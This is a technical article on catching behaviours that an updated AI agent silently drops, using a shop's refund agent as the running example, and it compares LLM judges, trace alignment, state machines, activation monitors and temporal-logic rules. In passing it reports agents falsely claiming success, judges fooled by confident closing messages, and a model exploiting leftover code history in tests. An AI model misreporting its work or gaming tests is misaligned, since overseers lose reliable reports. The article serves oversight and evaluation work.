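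GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini then each judged a sample of 295 runs under five prompts. One prompt showed the whole run and asked only whether the agent had completed the task. Another left out the agent's last message, a third left out everything the agent had written, a fourth told the judge to go through the run turn byturn, and a fifth gave the judge a checklist.

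Advani scored the judges by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher failure score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1.0. The best of the 25 combinations was Sonnet 4.5 without the agent's last message, at 0.640. None of these judges is a current frontier model, so newer models may do better.

The checklist had almost no effect. It asked, for instance, whether the agent had made all the required tool calls and whether their results showed success. Compared with the simple question, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 0.576, Llama rose from 0.530 to 0.538 and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 0.573 to 0.517. The largest gain was o3-mini's, from 0.478 to 0.522. The checklist didn't name the required tool calls, so the judge still had to work out what should have happened. Advani also gave three of the judges the full task description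 with the list of expected actions. Sonnet 4.5 then did a little better than with the simple question, reaching 0.632, but Llama barely changed.

The agent's tone seems to be part of the reason. Three of the judges gave much lower failure scores to failed runs that ended with confident language than to failed runs in which the agent admitted a problem. In a small follow-up test, Advani took failed runs in which the agent had admitted a problem and had their last messages rewritten to sound successful, leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 each changed its verdict in 11 of 45 cases.

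A second experiment used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps such as email and payments. The judges saw only the agent's calls to the apps, and the best AUROC was 0.537. Advani concludes that the judges mistook long and complex activity for completion. That is plausible, but the score is weak evidence for it because all 200 runs in the sample had failed. The agent claimed success in half of them and admitted failure in the other half, so a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and scored 0.5.

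Much simpler detectors did better than AI judges. Advani trained standard classifiers on how often words and word pairs occurred in the runs. The main classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on τ²-bench tasks it hadn't seen in training, and 0.95 on AppWorld, where it used sequences of app calls instead of words. Advani reports that when each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the τ²-bench detector found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%.

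This last comparison is unfair to the judge. The published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the detector's test but about 45% in the judge's. If 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes. AUROC is a better comparison because it doesn't depend on this share, and it still favours the detector, at 0.83 against the judge's 0.64.

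The detector needs labelled examples of failure, which the judges didn't have. A shop that doesn't yet know its agent is skipping the policy lookup has no such examples to train on. The detector also works much less well in a new setting. Its AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.70 when it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse.

### What an agent's own report is worth

An agent's report of success is useful evidence only if the agent makes it more often after succeeding than after failing. In AppWorld, two of the four agent designs reported success every time they finished a task, whatever the result, so their reports couldn't show which finished tasks had worked.

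The other two designs sometimes reported failure. Advani's counts imply that they reported success 2,014 times and that 1,425 of those reports, or about 71%, were false. All 454 of their reports of failure were correct. These agents ran on older models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the 71% may not be typical of agents today. It still makes sense to take an agent's reports of failure seriously and to check its reports of success.

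The newer models on τ²-bench were more honest, though not uniformly. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failed runs and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Over all the models, 82.5% of runs succeeded. Suppose that every successful run ended with a claim of success. Among runs with such a claim, the share that really succeeded would be

8,146 / (8,146 + 616) ≈ 93%

So hearing "it's done" raises the probability of success from 82.5% to 93% at most, and at least one in roughly 14 such claims is false.

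An agent's written reasoning is also part of its own account. Advani found that in false successes, Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

The agent's report may be even weaker evidence when a step was skipped. The new refund agent can truthfully report that it issued the refund and not mention the policy. It may also write "refund approved in line with our policy" in its note without having read any policy. The list of tool calls is better evidence because the harness records it, so the model can't add a call by claiming to have made it.

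### Let a program find the gap

Finding what is missing and deciding whether it matters are separate jobs, and a program can do much of the first. If the shop has an old run for a similar request, a few lines of code can list the tools called in each run and subtract one list from the other:

{verify identity, fetch order, read policy, issue refund, write note} − {verify identity, fetch order, issue refund, write note} = {read policy}

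The program applies the same check every time, however confident the agent's closing message is. The shop can then ask an AI judge a much narrower question: "The agent issued this refund without reading the policy. Could the policy have changed the decision?" The judge needs the order and the policy to answer, but it no longer has to notice the missing step.

The gift question involves no tool call, so comparing lists of tool calls can't show that it is missing. The shop can still add it to a list of expected behaviours and have a model answer a yes-or-no question about each run, namely whether the agent asked who should receive the money. The model then looks for a specific question instead of having to notice that something is missing.

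Fox and colleagues tested this approach on their medical notes. One model listed the facts established in the consultation without seeing the note, and another checked whether the note contained each fact. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that told one model to follow the same procedure and gave it room to reason flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively. These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because Fox works at Composo, a company that runs AI judges in production, and the researchers chose the rules for raising a flag after seeing the data. Both methods clearly beat the judges that read the whole note and gave one verdict, but they still missed most omissions.

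Separate verdicts seem to matter more than the list. Fox and colleagues attribute about a third of the improvement to the list of facts and the rest to a verdict on each one. That could explain why Advani's judges gained so little from the list of expected actions, since they still had to give one verdict on the whole run.

The list must also be selective. A cruder method in the same study checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged any note that didn't fully cover them all. It flagged 98.7% of the correct notes, because no real note contains everything that came up in the consultation. A program that reported every difference between two runs of an agent would have the same problem, since even an unchanged agent varies from run to run.

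Judges also need guidance on which omissions matter. When two frontier models graded the importance of the same medical details without instructions, they agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two graders with written criteria reached 0.66, although the models and most of the details had also changed. The refund shop's criteria could say that an omission is serious if it could have changed who received money or how much. The judge would then have to check each skipped lookup against the order, and would see that the omission mattered more for the opened headphones than for the jumper.

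## Recording earlier runs and aligning new ones with them

Once the refund shop has an old run, it can easily subtract one run's tool calls from the other's. It has to record the old run while the old version still works. If another company hosts the model and later withdraws it, the stored traces are the only evidence of what the old version did.

### Making the recordings

The shop first chooses a version as its baseline. *Validating agentic behavior when "correct" isn't deterministic* (Mittal and Sharma, 2026) recommends using a handful of verified traces from a stable version for regression tests. Verification matters because the version now in use may already have faults. Somebody should check some of its traces using the five-step procedure, and store them with the prompt, the model's name and the harness code.

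The engineers then choose test requests and run the old version several times on each. The requests should include gift orders and opened electronics, so that the rarer behaviours have a chance to appear.

The traces must also contain enough detail. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 studies, distinguishes logs that show only that a call took place from logs that also contain its inputs and results. If the shop's log shows only that the agent read the policy, nobody can later tell whether it read the section on electronics or the one on delivery.

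Two traces almost never match word for word, so the shop reduces each one to a list of events with standard names. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) do this with a few fixed rules in *Automata from Agent Traces*. A message that contains a tool call becomes the tool's name, and one that contains a labelled action or a command becomes that action or command. Any other message becomes its sender and type, such as "assistant: text". For one coding agent, they grouped 175 different commands into seven categories.

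The level of detail in the record determines which losses a comparison can find. If the shop kept only the sender and type of each message, reading the policy and fetching the order would both become "assistant: tool call", and the comparison would show only that the new version makes one call fewer. Even if the shop also recorded tool names, the gift question would still be "assistant: text", like everything else the agent writes to the customer. It needs its own label, which a model can assign.

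Standard names can also hide a difference. Wang and colleagues warn that records with the same structure don't necessarily mean the same thing. If the old policy tool returned the full text and the new one returns a two-line summary, the events will match even though the agent has lost most of the information. Renaming a tool causes the opposite problem. Unless the shop maps both names to one event, every run after the rename will seem to lack one step and contain a new one.

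Finally, the shop stores the tool results so that both versions get the same orders and the same policy. Otherwise a difference between a January run and a March run might come only from a change in the shop. Stored results don't cover calls that only the new version makes, such as a search with different words, but a small simulated shop with fixed data can answer those too.

The simulation must start afresh for each run. Anthropic found that Claude gained an unfair advantage in some internal tests by reading the code history left over from previous trials. The refund agent could similarly find a note from the last run that the policy allows the refund. It would then have less reason to look up the policy, and the test would show an omission caused by the leftover note.

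### How much an unchanged agent varies

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much runs differ when nothing about the agent changes. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. The ten tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so all the variation came from the models.

To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions) that turn one list of tool names into the other:

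similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer list

The similarity of tool sequences between pairs of runs averaged 0.87. Ten runs of one task produced an average of 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences, depending on the model. The arguments that the agents passed to the tools varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69, and fewer than 5% of the final answers matched exactly. Vague requests, such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", lowered the similarity of tool sequences from 0.89 to 0.79.

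A refund run that has lost one of its five steps has a similarity of 0.80 with the original, not far below the 0.87 between runs of an unchanged agent. A tester who saw only the score could easily mistake the lost step for ordinary variation. The comparison is rough because most of Yagubyan's runs had only two or three calls, so a single difference lowered the score a lot. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, are also no longer current.

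Differences in tool sequence mattered more to correctness than differences in arguments. When a model's tool sequences were highly consistent on a task, 90.2% of its runs were correct, compared with 61.2% otherwise. Argument consistency was not significantly related to correctness. The scoring partly explains the first result, because a run that omitted a required tool counted as incorrect. Still, it seems sensible to compare tool names strictly and most arguments loosely, with exceptions such as the amount of a refund.

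Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two calls, because 60% of first differences appeared there. That share is unsurprising when runs are so short, and monitoring only those calls wouldn't help the refund shop, whose agent reads the policy in its third step.

This variation makes a single reference trace (a recorded run that serves as a model of how to do the task) unreliable. Suppose the old refund agent had read the policy in only 90% of its runs. If the shop happened to choose one of the other 10% as its reference, comparing new runs with it could not reveal that the agent had stopped reading the policy. A single trace can also cause false alarms if it contains an optional step, such as fetching the order a second time. If the agent does this in 30% of its runs, 70% of an unchanged agent's runs will seem to have lost a step.

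### Aligning two traces

Process mining, the study of business processes through their records, has a standard way to find where a run departs from a model, called alignment (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025, *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*). An alignment pairs each step of the run with a step of the model where possible. A step found only in the run is an insertion, and a step found only in the model is missing from the run. Each unpaired step adds a penalty, and the algorithm searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty.

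The old refund run can take the place of the model:

| Reference trace | New run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | Verify identity | Match |
| Fetch order | Fetch order | Match |
| Read policy | (nothing) | Missing |
| Issue refund | Issue refund | Match |
| Write note | Write note | Match |

The alignment also gives a score, called fitness. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, spell out the formula, which they use to compare a language model's mathematical reasoning with that of a stronger model:

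fitness = 1 − cost of the best alignment / cost of the worst case

In the worst case nothing matches, so all five reference steps are missing and all four steps of the new run are insertions. If every unpaired step costs 1, the worst case costs 9 and the best alignment costs 1:

fitness = 1 − 1 / (5 + 4) ≈ 0.89

That seems a high score for an agent that no longer reads the policy, and a harmless change can score lower. If the new version reads the policy before it fetches the order, the best alignment counts one of these two steps as missing in its old place and inserted in its new one. That makes 2 mismatches out of a possible 10, so fitness falls to 0.80. The loss is even harder to see in long runs, since a run that lacks one of 50 steps scores 1 − 1 / (50 + 49), or 0.99.

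Lee and colleagues' formula allows a different weight for each step. If a missing policy lookup has a weight of 5 and everything else keeps a weight of 1, the worst case rises to 13 and fitness falls to 1 − 5/13, or about 0.62. But somebody has to set the weights, and anyone who knows that the policy lookup deserves a 5 could write a check for it directly. The alignment is most useful for the line "Read policy: missing", because it identifies the missing step without anyone having to anticipate it.

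### Matching modes in common tools

Engineers can use existing tools to align runs. LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes four ways to match a run with a reference trace, and Google's agent toolkit, ADK, offers three. The table applies them to a run that lacks the policy lookup, one that has an extra tool call, and one that swaps two steps.

| Mode | Condition for a pass | Lookup missing | Extra call | Steps swapped |
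|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (ADK), strict (LangChain) | The same calls in the same order | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Unordered (LangChain) | The same calls in any order | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| In order (ADK) | All reference calls in order, perhaps with others between them | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Any order (ADK), superset (LangChain) | All reference calls in any order, perhaps with others | Fails | Passes | Passes |
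| Subset (LangChain) | No calls that the reference lacks | Passes | Fails | Passes |

Only the subset mode fails to catch the omission. LangChain recommends it for checking that an agent makes no unnecessary calls, and it does that well, but by its definition an agent that calls no tools at all would also pass. A team that switches to a cheaper model might choose this mode to confirm that the new model makes fewer unnecessary calls.

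The superset and any-order modes catch the missing lookup without failing runs that include extra steps. But they would accept a run in which the agent pays the refund before reading the policy. The in-order mode rejects that run, but it also rejects a run in which the agent harmlessly reads the policy before fetching the order.

Default settings can also fail healthy runs or miss lost behaviour. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if their arguments are the same. Arguments vary so much between runs of one agent that a healthy run could fail because it searched the policy for "headphones" instead of "electronics". ADK averages its scores over all invocations in a test case and compares the average with a threshold. If one of ten invocations skips its lookup and scores 0 while the others score 1, the average is 0.9, which passes a threshold of 0.8.

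Most of these modes compare only tool calls, so they can't detect the loss of the gift question. LangChain's strict mode also compares the sequence of messages, but not their content. It would detect that the conversation had become shorter, but not that the agent had asked about something else instead.

### Learning a model from many traces

Several recordings can replace the single reference trace. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (Mittal and Sharma, 2026) describes a method that combines two to ten runs known to be correct into one graph. The method then looks for the steps that every path to the goal passes through, which compiler engineers call dominators. A new run passes if it contains all the dominators in the right order, whatever else it does. If it fails, the method names the missing step.

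They tested this on an agent that operates the code editor VS Code by looking at the screen. A loading screen that appears in only some runs is optional, but the search box is a dominator because no run can reach the search results without it. The method separated successful runs from failed ones with 100% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the agent's own reports. The result is strong, but the evidence is narrow because all the runs came from the test suite of one VS Code extension.

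In the refund example, "read policy" is a dominator if all the recordings contain it. The method would classify the gift question as incidental, because most requests don't concern gifts. The shop could build a separate model from gift orders alone, but the old version asked the question on only 96% of those orders. The chance that ten recordings all contain it is therefore 0.96^10, or about 66%. About a third of the time, at least one recording would lack the question, and it would again be optional in the model.

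Using fewer recordings creates the opposite problem. With only two recordings, a habit that appears in half of all runs has a 25% chance of appearing in both, and the method would then treat it as required. Counting how often each behaviour occurs avoids having to class it as either required or optional, but takes many more runs.

Cho and colleagues keep more of the variation. They build a finite-state machine, a diagram of states connected by permitted steps, in three stages:

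1. They arrange all the recorded sequences in a tree, in which runs share a branch until they first differ.
2. They merge all points in the tree that follow the same event, so that there is one state per event plus a starting state.
3. They delete any transition that appeared only once, unless it was the only way to continue.

The result is a map of which event may directly follow which. On twelve public datasets, these machines had between 7 and 43 states and took less than a second to build. They accepted at least 99.7% of the steps, on average, in new runs from the same agents. Comparing these runs with a single reference trace would have rejected many of them, since most had a full sequence of events that never occurred in the training data.

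The datasets included failed runs as well as successful ones. A shop that wants a baseline would use only runs that it accepts. It also needs enough of them to see the rare transitions. Cho and colleagues show that, if runs are independent, N recordings are enough to capture all r transitions with probability 1 − δ when

N ≥ (1/p) × ln(r/δ)

Here p is the share of runs that contain the rarest transition. If the refund agent has ten transitions, the rarest appears in 5% of runs, and the shop wants 95% certainty, it needs 20 × ln(200), or about 106 recordings.

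The machine built from the old refund agent has no transition from "fetch order" to "issue refund", so it rejects a run that skips the policy. But suppose some customers return two items. The old agent reads the policy before the first refund, then fetches the second order and issues that refund without reading the policy again. Once this has happened twice, the machine contains a direct transition from "fetch order" to "issue refund". Its state records only the latest event, so it now accepts a run that never reads the policy. A rule that the agent must read the policy before the first refund would still catch this run.

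Cho and colleagues altered recorded traces and counted how many the machines rejected. Deletions were indeed hard to detect on the three τ²-bench datasets, where the machines rejected only 61% to 80% of traces with a step deleted, compared with 93% to 95% of traces with two neighbouring steps swapped. On coding and desktop tasks, they rejected 97% or 98% of traces with a step deleted. The method cannot detect a step missing from the end, because a run may stop in any state. For example, if the refund agent stopped writing its note, the machine would still accept every run.

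The share of steps that a machine could follow also did not predict failure, with an AUROC of about 0.50, the same as guessing. Classifiers trained on labelled failures reached an AUROC of up to 0.94, using features such as how often a run visited each state and how unlikely its transitions were. On τ²-bench, a single machine built from four models' runs could follow all of those runs perfectly. Switching models may therefore leave the set of permitted steps unchanged and affect only how often the agent takes each one.

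### SILENT-Bench and the detection of unfinished tasks

A monitor can also compare runs by what happens inside the model. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested this on SILENT-Bench, a collection of runs on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. They call a run a silent failure if the agent misses the goal without an error or crash. The failure is an omission if the agent stops when it could still achieve the goal, and a harmful action if some step makes the goal impossible to achieve.

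To tell these apart, they replayed each failed run and checked after every database change whether the correct actions could still produce the right end state. The agent had made that end state unreachable in only 66 of the 596 failures. Most of the others ended with a polite message, often one that handed the customer to a human colleague.

This definition of omission is narrower than the one the refund shop needs. If the new refund agent skips the policy and still pays the right amount, SILENT-Bench would count the run as a success.

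The main test used 660 runs of an agent built on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, of which 64 had succeeded. The detector learned only from successful runs. Just before each of the agent's steps, it read the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. For each of these numbers, it calculated the mean and standard deviation over the successful runs. The score of a step is its typical distance from the mean, in standard deviations:

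z = √(average of ((h − μ)/σ)²)

Here h is an activation, μ its mean and σ its standard deviation, and the average covers all the activations. A run's score is its highest z. When the detector scored a successful run, the researchers left that run out of the reference.

| Signal | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal activations | 0.787 |
| Number of steps | 0.716 |
| Length of transcript | 0.640 |
| Similarity of text to successful runs | 0.551 |
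| AI judge (Mistral 24B) | 0.433 |

The activations clearly beat transcript length and text similarity. Their lead over step count is less clear, since the two 95% intervals overlap. Removing the effect of length lowered the activations' score to 0.679. The AI judge labelled 99% of the runs failures, and its confidence ranked them no better than chance.

The text similarity score depended heavily on which model played the customer. In a smaller set of runs, it was 0.805 with GPT-4o but only 0.547 with a local model. The activations scored about 0.8 with both. A shop that builds a text-based monitor using simulated customers is likely to get different results with real ones.

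Some failed runs contained tool errors, which a monitor could notice without these methods. Removing those runs left the researchers with 73 failures to compare with 62 successes. The activations then reached an AUROC of 0.624, with a 95% interval from 0.523 to 0.720. This is the relevant figure for fully silent omissions, and it is only modestly better than guessing.

Most alarms would also be false. If the monitor is allowed to flag 10% of good runs and 5% of all runs fail, only a quarter of its alarms point to real failures. These figures imply that it catches about 63% of failures. In 1,000 runs, it would catch around 32 of the 50 failures and also flag 95 good runs. If only 1% of runs fail, 94% of the alarms are false. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

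SILENT-Bench tests whether a monitor can recognise unfinished tasks, not whether it can find what changed between two versions. Naagarajan and Streif state that the reference stops being valid when the agent changes. Two models may not have the same number of activations, so the refund shop couldn't use this method to measure how far its new model is from its old one. If another company hosts the model and returns only text, the shop couldn't read the activations at all.

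Detectors that use only ordinary traces tend to flag agents that do too much. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on sets of 4,275 and 894 traces, and the best reached 98% and 95% accuracy. The number of tools and steps was among the strongest signals, because most of the abnormal runs looped or hit errors, which made them longer. The few abnormal runs that the classifiers missed tended to be short, without loops or errors. The researchers list answers that lack important details as a silent failure, but they labelled traces only for loops, errors and departures from the expected path. The high accuracies are therefore weak evidence of how well the classifiers detect missing details.

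### Whether to grade the path or the result

A serious objection to comparing new runs with earlier ones is that agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers didn't foresee. For this reason, Anthropic considers it too rigid to check that an agent made certain tool calls in a certain order. Its guide says it is often better to "grade what the agent produced, not the path it took". In one example, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy on a τ²-bench task, which gave the customer a better solution but failed the test as written. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* also advises against enforcing a fixed tool sequence on complex tasks.

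*Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks traces against them. On 424 traces from τ²-bench, AgentPex found violations that scoring by outcome had missed. Cao and colleagues found something similar. Google also recommends looking beyond the result, at whether the agent's steps solved the problem "successfully and safely".

The objection is right that exact matching makes a bad pass mark. Even an unchanged agent takes different routes, so a test that accepts only one will fail good runs, and engineers will learn to ignore it. But a comparison of versions can report differences without failing any run. If it shows that "read policy" is missing from 1,000 of 1,000 new runs, an engineer can spend a few minutes looking into it and may find that the policy is now in the prompt.

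A step also deserves a strict check if its absence would not reliably show in the result. If an agent finds an order with one search instead of two, the order itself shows that the search worked. But a refund to a fraudster looks the same in the database as a refund to a customer, so the only way to know that the agent verified the customer's identity is to look at the path. Anthropic's illustrative refund test requires an identity check, and its illustrative coding test requires the agent to read the relevant files and run the tests. A missing policy lookup shows in the result only when an exception applies, so checking for the lookup directly is safer than waiting for such a request.

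### Baselines that are incomplete or out of date

Comparing new runs with a baseline can't reveal a behaviour that the agent lost before the baseline was recorded. If the refund agent stopped asking about gifts in spring and the shop recorded its baseline in summer, the question will be missing from both the old runs and the new ones. Checking the baseline against the written procedure catches some of these losses, but not this one, because the gift question was never in the procedure. Only recordings from before the spring would reveal the loss, which is a good reason to keep old baselines after replacing them.

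Old baselines also help detect slow decline. Suppose each update lowers the rate of policy lookups by four percentage points. Each comparison with the previous version shows a small drop that could be chance. After five updates, the rate has fallen from 100% to 80%, and a comparison with the first baseline shows this clearly.

Automatic updates make the problem worse. Mittal and Sharma plan to let their model learn continuously from new runs that pass. In their method, a step is essential only if every successful path includes it. If one refund run passes without a policy lookup and is added to the model, the lookup becomes optional, and the method no longer flags runs that skip it. A person should therefore approve each run that enters the baseline, or at least each change to the list of essential steps.

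Once the policy is in the prompt, the agent no longer needs to look it up, so somebody has to remove the lookup from the reference and note why. A baseline can also become outdated because the shop has changed. If the shop extends its limit on opened electronics from 14 to 30 days, the stored tool results still contain the old limit. They remain usable for comparing what two versions of the agent do, since both receive the same text, but not for checking whether refunds are correct under the new limit.

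If the old model is still available, the engineers can rerun it with the new policy and tools to get a fresh baseline. If it isn't, they have to review the new version's runs by hand before accepting them as the next baseline. Recordings need a clear owner and continual maintenance, as Anthropic recommends for test suites.

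## Rules that every run should satisfy

An alignment compares a new run with a whole recorded run, so it also reports harmless differences, such as reading the policy before fetching the order. The refund shop can instead write down only the rules it expects every acceptable run to satisfy, which are called invariants. An example is "the agent reads the policy before it issues a refund". The agent can otherwise work in any order.

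### Three forms of rule

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. Three expressions are enough here, and each has a plain meaning in a run that has ended:

- F a: event a happens now or at some later point in the run.
- G(…): the statement in brackets is true at every point from now to the end.
- ¬b W a: event b does not happen until a has happened. If a never happens, b never happens either.

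| Form | In words | Formula | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | X happens | F x | F policy |
| Response | After X, Y follows | G(x → F y) | G(refund → F note) |
| Precedence | No Y before X | ¬y W x | ¬refund W policy |

In its run, the new version verifies identity, fetches the order, issues the refund and writes a note. The run breaks the existence rule because none of these four events is a policy lookup. It breaks the precedence rule at the third event, where the agent issues the refund without an earlier lookup. It satisfies the response rule because a note follows the refund.

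Response rules and precedence rules are easy to confuse. The response rule "after reading the policy, the agent issues a refund" would prevent the agent from declining a refund once it had read the policy, but a run that issued a refund without reading the policy would still satisfy the rule. *Response Property Pattern*, a reference page by the computer scientist Matthew Dwyer, explains that a response rule allows effects to occur without their causes. To catch a skipped precondition, the shop needs a precedence rule, such as "the agent issues a refund only after reading the policy".

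These forms come from hardware and software verification. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 511 of them, or 92%, fitted a small set of patterns. Response was the most common, with 245 examples, while existence and precedence had 26 each. The 92% is slightly inflated because the researchers and their associates wrote 139 of the specifications after the patterns existed, but the share is still 89% without those. About ten of the specifications were clearly wrong, so copying a formula from a list such as Dwyer's *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* is safer than composing one.

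*DECLARE* (Pesic, Schonenberg and van der Aalst, 2007) applied rules of this kind to business processes. Traditional workflow software prescribes the steps, which suits a factory better than a hospital. In Declare, a designer states constraints and people may work in any way that satisfies them, which is also a reasonable way to treat an agent.

### A rule that never applies always holds

If the agent declines a request without reading the policy, the run satisfies ¬refund W policy, since it contains no refund. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. The shop needs a second rule, ¬decline W policy, to cover these runs.

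A rule can completely hide a loss if the new version no longer shows the trigger, because a run without the trigger satisfies the rule vacuously. Suppose the old version nearly always names the relevant clause in its note after reading the policy. The shop writes this as G(policy → F clause), and the old version satisfies it in 97% of runs. The new version never reads the policy and never names a clause, so it satisfies the rule in 100% of runs, which would look like an improvement on a dashboard.

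The rule for the gift question, G(gift → F ask), has a milder form of the problem. Here "gift" means that the order record shows a gift, so an agent that never asks still satisfies the rule in every run without one. The triggers of a rule are the agent's opportunities to comply, so the shop should again divide by the number of opportunities. For each rule, it should track how often the trigger occurred and how often the agent then complied, and a sharp fall in the first number should raise a separate alarm. For a precedence rule, the trigger is the later event, in this case the refund.

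*PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checked 359 retail runs from τ²-bench against five rules, one of which allows an agent to cancel only pending orders. Of the 265 runs that the benchmark counted as successes, 21 (7.9%) broke at least one rule. The rate could be higher among runs to which the rules applied, because runs that never triggered a rule counted as satisfying it. The researchers marked runs "unknown" when the traces lacked the facts to decide. Among the 94 failed runs, 19 broke a rule, but this figure may be inflated because the researchers derived the rules by reading those same failures.

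Refusals are another way to satisfy a rule by doing nothing. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) required every file name, identifier and number in an agent's answer to appear in some tool result. When they told the model Gemma-4-31B to answer only from retrieved evidence or refuse, the share of answers that met this requirement rose from 1.6% to 13.1%. Most of the gain came from refusals, which contain nothing to check. Only 3.4% of its answers were both supported and correct.

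A tester can also make the trigger happen. *AgenTest* (2026) rewrites each rule to make its preconditions explicit, then sets up the environment and a simulated customer to meet them. For the gift rule, the shop would create gift orders and have a simulated customer return them.

### Rules about the future need a deadline

A live monitor may check the refund agent when it has issued a refund but has not yet written its note. The agent hasn't broken G(refund → F note) at that point, because the note may still come. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) therefore uses three verdicts: satisfied, violated, and neither yet.

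Whether a monitor can detect a violation before the run ends depends on the rule. Elkoussy and Perez call a rule enforceable if a run can break it partway through, so that nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For example, a refund without an earlier lookup breaks the rule that a lookup must come first, so a monitor can stop the refund call before it executes. The rule "a note follows eventually" can't be broken partway through, because the note could still come later, and their system checks such rules only after the run has ended. This is fine for a refund that takes a minute, but if the agent works for days, the violation is detected too late, and if the agent hangs and never ends its run, the rule is never checked.

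A deadline lets a monitor detect a missing step during the run. The rule "A note follows within two steps of the refund" is broken as soon as two steps pass without a note. The deadline can also be another event. Maggi, Westergaard and colleagues, in *Runtime Verification of LTL-Based Declarative Process Models* (2011), track combinations of rules as well as single ones, because two rules can come into conflict during a run. Suppose a shop requires a note after every refund and forbids any action after the agent's closing message. If the agent issues a refund and then sends the closing message without writing a note, it can no longer satisfy both rules, and a monitor can raise the alarm immediately.

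Counting steps doesn't help if the agent hangs, because no further steps arrive. The shop then needs a timeout, which starts a timer at the refund and raises an alarm unless the note arrives within the time limit. If the shop sets the limit to the longest delay in 60 recorded baseline runs, an unchanged agent will exceed it about once in 61 runs, or 16 times per 1,000. If that is too many alarms, the shop can allow more time.

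A timeout still needs a trigger, which may also be missing. If the shop's logging breaks, the monitor receives no refund records and starts no timers. Engineers therefore have each system send a heartbeat, a small signal at fixed intervals, and have a separate program raise an alarm when the signal is late. They also set alerts for missing data. In the monitoring system Prometheus, for example, an alert for "fewer than ten policy lookups per hour" does not fire if the lookup count has disappeared, because there is no number to compare with ten. A separate function tests whether the data exist.

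Missing-data alerts work for rare behaviours too, but slowly. The old agent asked the gift question in 4.8% of runs. The chance of it going 140 consecutive runs without asking is 0.952^140, or about 0.1%, so an alert after 140 such runs would rarely be false. False alerts would be more common in a season with few gifts. The shop could avoid them by sending the agent an invented gift order every hour and raising an alarm if it doesn't ask the question. An ordinary heartbeat would show only that the agent is running.

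### Mining rules from the baseline

So far, somebody at the shop has had to think of every rule. Rule mining removes much of that burden. The best-known early tool is Daikon, which Michael Ernst and colleagues built in the late 1990s to infer invariants of ordinary programs from their runs. It works in four stages:

1. It records the values of a program's variables at fixed points, such as the start and end of each function.
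2. It generates candidate rules from templates, such as "x is never 0" or "x is less than y".
3. It deletes every candidate that a recorded value contradicts.
4. It reports only those survivors that are unlikely to have held by chance.

As an example of the last stage, suppose x can take 100 values, including 0, and all are equally likely. The chance that 0 never appears in ten samples is 0.99^10, or about 90%, so the rule "x is never 0" could easily hold by coincidence. The chance that 0 never appears in 500 samples is below 1%, so if the rule still holds then, it is worth reporting.

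The same method works on events, with existence, response and precedence as the templates. The refund agent's five steps form 20 ordered pairs, so there are five candidate rules for existence and 20 each for response and precedence. Suppose the shop has 60 baseline runs, and all of them contain the five steps in the usual order. Then 25 of the 45 candidates survive, including all five existence rules, ten response rules and ten precedence rules.

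The new version breaks five of these 25 rules because its runs never look up the policy. The five rules require a lookup at some point in the run, after the identity check, after fetching the order, before the refund and before the note. Nobody had to suspect beforehand that the lookup might disappear. Four other rules that mention the lookup hold vacuously, since no lookup occurs. Grouping the alarms by missing event helps avoid the nuisance of five alarms for one omission.

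Deleting a candidate after one counterexample is too strict for agents. The old version asked the gift question on 48 of 50 gift orders, so the two exceptions would delete the rule. Miners of event rules therefore use two measures. Support is the number of times the trigger and the expected event occurred together, and confidence is the share of triggers that the expected event followed:

confidence = 48 / 50 = 96%

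A miner that keeps rules with at least 90% confidence would keep this one. The miner also needs a minimum support, because a rule that held three times out of three has 100% confidence but almost no evidence. With a minimum support of ten, the shop would need more than 200 ordinary runs to find the gift rule.

A rule with high confidence is uninteresting if the expected event occurs in almost every run anyway. "After a gift order, a note follows" has a confidence of 100%, but a note follows every other order too. Lift is the confidence divided by how often the expected event occurs in all runs. It is 1 for the note and 96 / 4.8 = 20 for the gift question, which means the agent asks the question specifically because of gifts.

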